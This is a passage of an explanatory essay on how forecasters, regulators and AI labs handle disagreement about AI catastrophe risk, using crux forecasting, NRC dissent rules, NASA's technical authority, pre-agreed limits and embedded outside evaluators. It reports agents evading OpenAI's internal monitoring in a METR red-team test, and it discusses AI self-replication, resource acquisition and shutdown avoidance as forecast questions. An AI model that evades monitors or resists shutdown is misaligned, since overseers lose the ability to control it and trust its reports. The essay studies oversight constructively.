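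A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the results pointed out that the sceptics' summary had left out an important argument. The concerned group had written that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi contrasted this with the sceptics' usual approach of listing the things that must go wrong. The choice of starting point can change the estimate enormously. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1%. If avoiding one requires five successes, each with a 95% chance, the probability of at least one failure is about 23%. These figures are invented, but they nearly reproduce the two medians, and none of the individual steps sounds unreasonable.

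### Questions that could change someone's mind

In this experiment, a crux was a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the probability of the catastrophe. Most had to have an answer by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 and collected quick forecasts on 33. For each of these, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of the catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the probability of the catastrophe if the answer was no.

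They then scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from it:

value of information = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the person's present estimate of catastrophe, c is the chance of a "yes", and y and n are the estimates after a "yes" or a "no". D measures how far the new estimate is from the old one, and is zero if the estimate doesn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a crux a 35% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to 28%, and a "no" would lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer is worth about 2% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Such a low value was typical of the best questions for the concerned group.

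The table gives the median answers for six of the questions. The last two columns show the estimate of catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no".

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": sceptics | Catastrophe: concerned | Catastrophe: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
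| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe? | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will the United States require testing before AI systems are deployed? | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will AI forecast better than a team of superforecasters? | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
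| Will AI solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The METR question would do the most to narrow the disagreement between opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, whose forecast is 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, whose forecast is 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap from about 23 points to 30. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of the first result, so the gap should average about 21.7 points afterwards, one point less than before. By the researchers' own measure, the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

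Most of that reduction would come from Yael worrying less after years without bad news, rather than from both of them moving toward a middle position. A bad result, which both would find more alarming, would push them further apart.

The groups disagreed far more on the fourth question, at 80% against 10%, yet the typical member of either group said the answer would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Two factions can therefore argue bitterly about a forecast that has little to do with their main dispute. Before a test, a safety team and a product team could save time by asking each other what result would change their estimates of the danger.

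People's answers to such questions are not very stable, however. The researchers twice asked the concerned group to estimate the probability of catastrophe if AI caused two large and worsening disasters by 2030. The median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. The second estimate was lower than the group's estimate without any disasters.

### The answers so far

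At least one of the questions in the table now appears to have an answer. The mathematical problems included the Riemann hypothesis, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's AI in November 2026. The people labelled sceptics had expected more of AI on this question, giving such a solution a 20% chance while the concerned group gave it 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1.

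The proof was the AI achievement that would most impress outsiders, but it was nearly useless as a crux because participants expected it to barely change their estimates of the danger. The typical sceptic expected to move to 0.12%, and the typical concerned participant to 20%.

Recent evidence on the question about forecasting skill seems to favour the concerned group, which had given AI a 33% chance of beating superforecasters in 2030, against the sceptics' 19%. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that a team of the ten best AI systems had tied statistically with a team of ten professional forecasters. However, the AI team did not win, and the study specified its own set of 100 questions.

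The METR question runs until the end of 2030. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 do not settle it, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models can do all three things in realistic conditions. The wording could also lead the camps into a new dispute about whether the condition has been met. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong objected that part of the test would be much harder than the rest for models that need specialized hardware.

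The 2022 tournament provides evidence mainly about the sceptics, who all came from it, because most of the concerned group were recruited separately. Its superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than its experts did. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups of forecasters about equally accurate overall.

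### Why the estimates barely moved

For each side, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated trusted colleagues as a source of information than that they were defending an entrenched identity. Someone whose reasoning you respect has probably changed their mind for a reason, and you may expect that reason to convince you too.

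Different starting assumptions could also keep the groups from agreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly continue to hold different estimates. These participants knowingly kept disagreeing, so they must have had different priors, not been perfectly rational, or both. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

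With priors that far apart, the participants would have needed very strong evidence to agree. Raising someone's estimate from 0.1% to 20% takes evidence that is about 250 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Eight weeks of discussion produced many arguments but few new facts about the year 2100, and an argument that someone has already heard should not change their estimate again.

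The sceptics could not even have expected to become much more worried. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If the chance were higher, the present estimate would be too low.

One reader of the institute's summary took the lack of movement as evidence against the concerned group, reasoning that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. The reader also thought safety researchers had more to lose by changing their minds, since their work matters much less if the risk is small. The first point would be stronger if superforecasters had earned their reputations on similar questions, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions with answers within two years.

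The experiment may have reinforced the division. It recruited people because they disagreed, put them in two named groups and had them represent those groups in debate. Participants wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team", and the data file has a column headed "Camp". Blake, who was placed with the sceptics, objected to the label and wrote, "I consider that I'm risk concerned". The long-run forecasts lend some support to Blake's objection. The sceptics' median chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being over the next thousand years was 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. The groups disagreed much more about when such things might happen than about whether they could.

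No comparison group had the same debate without the labels, so the study could not measure how much they mattered. Researchers could repeat it, sorting participants into camps privately and telling only a random half which camp they were in. If the unlabelled half converged more, the labels would be at least partly responsible for the disagreement. If neither half moved, different priors or thin evidence would be the more likely explanation.

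A company deciding about a release has an advantage over these participants, because it can often get an answer within months. Its teams could use the same method to agree on a test and record beforehand how each expects to respond to the result. Even if their estimates still differed, managers would learn which evidence was worth gathering.

### Who changed their mind at a public event

People with less settled views may be easier to move. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching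 surveys before and after the event.

Respondents twice estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
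|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity was not significantly related to respondents' estimates before the event, but afterwards the more familiar respondents gave lower estimates. Newcomers gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts' decline is based on only two people, and respondents rated their own expertise.

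The newcomers may have learned the most because more of the arguments were new to them. They may also have been the most willing to give the answer the speaker seemed to want, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison group or matching talk by a sceptic. The audience was also probably more worried than most people, since they chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5%.

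If newcomers are easier to persuade in either direction, the first team to brief a new engineer could have more influence than years of later debate. A laboratory could reduce that influence by having the safety and product teams brief new staff together.

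## Protected dissent, independent authority and outside reviewers

An engineer who has heard both teams' briefings may later find a problem that neither team mentioned. Better debates will not help if managers have already stopped listening to that engineer. Some organizations have therefore required someone to answer a warning, or have given technical authority to people who are not responsible for the schedule. Others have set limits in advance or brought in outside reviewers.

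### The right to an answer

Staff at the NRC, the American reactor regulator, can challenge its official positions by filing what it calls a differing professional opinion. In its current directive, the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. An employee or contractor normally discusses the disagreement with managers first and files a form if that fails. The NRC must already have taken an official position. A separate process, called non-concurrence, covers drafts.
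2. A programme manager screens the filing and can try to settle it informally, with a goal of ten business days.
3. If that fails, a panel of NRC experts who are independent of the issue reviews it. Panels normally have three members, one of them nominated by the person who filed.
4. The head of an NRC office or region, or a deputy, considers the panel's report and gives a decision with reasons. The goal is 135 business days.
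5. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the agency's top executive, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The goal is 77 business days.

A decision and an appeal could therefore take 212 business days, or about ten months, without missing either goal. Managers are supposed to act sooner if a filing seems to have immediate safety significance. The NRC does not accept anonymous filings, but another manager can stand in for someone who wants to keep their name confidential. The NRC may publish the papers once the case closes, but it doesn't have to.

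In the NRC's process, the panel has to respond to the argument, and a senior manager has to explain the decision. Nobody has to decide whether the person filing is an alarmist. The NRC also limits repeated complaints by refusing to reconsider an issue without significant new information.

A 2008 filing concerned how the NRC planned to close a long-running question about whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling. According to NRC records, the agency accepted the filing on 6 October, the day it arrived, and appointed a panel four weeks later. The appeal reached the agency's top executive in July 2009. The NRC (2010) released the case papers in June 2010, 20 months after the filing, including its response to a freedom-of-information request.

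Staff seldom use these processes. An NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with more than 2,500 employees. The number could be low because most staff agree with the drafts, because informal talks settle most disputes, or because people are afraid to object.

Some dissenters have been at least partly right. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, challenged the agency's approach to cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001, about a decade after he first raised his concerns, a group from the ACRS, the agency's independent safety advisers, found merit in several of them. The NRC has rejected other dissents, including one from Michael Peck, its senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. He argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults.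 The agency turned him down in 2014 and again on appeal. It may well have been right, but such earthquakes are rare, and decades could pass before one tests either position.

Fear of retaliation has been a concern for most of the programme's recent history. In 2002 a review panel recommended steps to reduce that fear, an appeal stage and a 120-day limit, according to NRC slides (2002). In 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisals and their "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns, and it used that study and several staff surveys when it revised the rules in 2023. The surveys can measure whether staff feel safe filing, but not whether their filings help the agency judge reactors more accurately. To test this, the NRC could ask outside engineers to re-examine a random sample of old filings without telling them which ones it had accepted.

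### Technical authority at NASA

Even when dissenters have a right to an answer, the decision still belongs to a manager, who may also be responsible for the schedule. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wanted to change that. Foam insulation had struck the shuttle's wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

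The board found that the managers who controlled the shuttle's budget and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. Of 4,222 items in the most critical categories, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would own the requirements, approve every waiver, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so its engineers could refuse a waiver without damaging their own project.

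NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to experts in particular systems and disciplines. NASA soon replaced this arrangement with a broader one, in which engineering, safety and medical staff have a separate reporting line from project managers. A disagreement can go up both lines as far as NASA's administrator.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

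Scolese and O'Connor distinguished the risk of losing the shuttle from the risk of losing the crew, a distinction that a label such as "anti-launch" would have hidden. Unlike the Challenger engineer who regretted not doing more, they had enough rank to state their objection openly, but they could not stop the launch by themselves.

The separation was also hard to maintain. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials in NASA's deep-space exploration programme were responsible for both technical oversight and programme management. Those officials faced the same conflict that the Columbia board had wanted to remove.

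The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the new authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights safely. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit.

### Limits agreed in advance

Less than three weeks before the launch, Griffin and his advisers had to decide what risk was acceptable. People can narrow such an argument by agreeing on a limit earlier. Suppose a lab decides in January to delay a release if testers get past a safeguard in more than 2% of 500 attempts. In June they succeed 14 times, or 2.8%, and anyone can see that this is over the limit, whichever team reports it.

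The argument may return when people dispute the measurement. If the product team shows that five of the successful attempts used access that no customer will have, the rate becomes 9 out of 495, or 1.8%, and the release can go ahead. Arguing about five attempts is better than arguing about each other's attitudes, but both teams still know which answer they want. The lab could prevent some of this by writing the counting rules in January and having someone decide which attempts are valid without knowing which succeeded.

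AI companies have adopted limits of this type. In September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied its own rule even though this meant extra work, but it also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the level.

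A company can also change the rule. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen this objection when it made the promise. Its staff could still agree that a model had crossed a limit, but they would have to argue again about whether to stop.

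Measuring whether a model had crossed a limit was difficult too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to automate AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with this survey:

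- The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.
- The survey began by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached the next risk level, and one table referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not do the same for people whose answers were reassuring.

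Some of the five may have misunderstood the question. But people can misunderstand a question in either direction, and rechecking only the worrying answers can only make the result look safer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

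METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion from a poor measurement, but the same survey could have led to a serious mistake with a more capable model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One disputed figure was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the public version of the August report put the speedup below a factor of two, while the private version called it plausible that the true figure was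 higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. People could argue about this number without using factional labels such as "doomer", but a figure so close to two could easily fall on either side depending on the indicator they chose.

No published study has compared labs that set limits in advance with labs that did not. The examples show that written limits make disagreements more specific and errors easier to find. METR could criticize the survey because Anthropic had given it the questions and the conclusion Anthropic drew from the answers.

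### Outside reviewers inside the labs

METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like" access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said evaluators should be experts, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. It wanted them to know almost as much about its systems as it did, because it could not publish everything relevant to safety.

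In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms varied.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and information, much like an employee | A handful of models and selected evaluations and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
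| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can request redactions; nothing published about internal-only models | Can request redactions; staff comments need confirmation |

OpenAI also agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication or remove confidential information.

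Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of that promise. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any requests for more access. However, Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give a board committee its full, unredacted findings.

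The rule about staff comments matters for avoiding factional labels. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer who privately thinks a system is more dangerous than the official estimate can point Apollo to evidence, but the engineer's own estimate may never become public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

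A company's formal power to censor a report can be a poor predictor of how much it removes. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. Two weeks later, under terms that gave METR much more access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Reviewers with more access to secrets probably see more that a company wants to remove. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it was unable to discuss.

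When readers can't see the evidence, they have to decide whether to trust the reviewer, so they ask again whose side the reviewer is on. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Cruwys and colleagues found that people see less risk in members of their own group, which gives some reason for concern. Someone at an AI company might instead suspect that people who choose to work at METR are already worried about AI.

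Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing more evidence would reduce the need for trust. Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to read a report and form their own views, instead of relying on the evaluators' overall judgment. This would also let them judge the evaluators. Confidentiality limits how much a company will publish, but it could often release a test's design and the number of failures without revealing how it trained the model.

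The best evidence that outside reviewers improve safety comes from a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. In October 2026 METR reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways and that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It might have made the change anyway, but METR had found a gap that anyone could understand, whatever they thought about the chance of catastrophe.

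Finding a gap does not necessarily make people's estimates more accurate. To test whether it does, OpenAI could ask staff before the next exercise to write down privately how many ways past the monitors they expect the outsiders to find. Managers could then see whether the safety or product team was closer, and whether both teams' estimates improved the next time. The exercise would accomplish little if managers ignored the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions.

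### Choosing a panel

Companies and governments also have to decide who reviews a dispute. A 1972 American law requires federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of points of view. The obvious way to achieve this balance is to choose equal numbers from each camp.

Choosing a panel equally from the two extremes can make the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose that in a company of 100 people, ten put the risk of a serious incident at 30%, ten put it at 0.1%, and the other 80 put it at 5%. The company's average is about 7%. A panel with three people from each extreme has an average of about 15% and no one who holds the most common view. Its members also know why the company chose them. If one of the worried members becomes less worried, the panel is no longer balanced, and the people that member was meant to represent may feel betrayed.

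Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev studied a similar problem in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017). They gave arbitration professionals an invented dispute and randomly varied which side had supposedly appointed them, and the participants tended to favour that side. The result may apply to the NRC's panels, since the person filing nominates a member. Puig and Strezhnev suggest hiding from arbitrators which side appointed them. The NRC could do the same, though in a small specialist office the member might guess who nominated them.

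Ignoring reviewers' affiliations has its own problems. On one National Academies panel that reviewed plans for a nuclear waste site, 13 members had worked for companies that produced or disposed of nuclear waste. Three had worked for opponents of nuclear facilities, one of them for both sides. That member later recalled that when some of the panel suggested adding scientists whom critics would trust, others scornfully rejected almost every candidate, calling one an "anti" type. The membership did not change, yet the panel unanimously concluded that the analysis supporting the site was fatally flawed. Anyone who had predicted a favourable verdict based on the members' past employers would have been wrong, but opponents might reasonably have rejected such a verdict from this panel.

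A lab could instead choose reviewers for what they know. A panel on a new safeguard might include someone who has tried to break it, someone who has studied failures of similar safeguards, and someone who knows how customers will use the system. If several people are qualified for a place, the lab could choose among them at random and record their private estimates before the first meeting. But if everyone qualified works for the team that built the safeguard, choosing at random will not make the panel independent. The lab may then have to borrow a specialist from a competitor, though that person would have other reasons to find fault.
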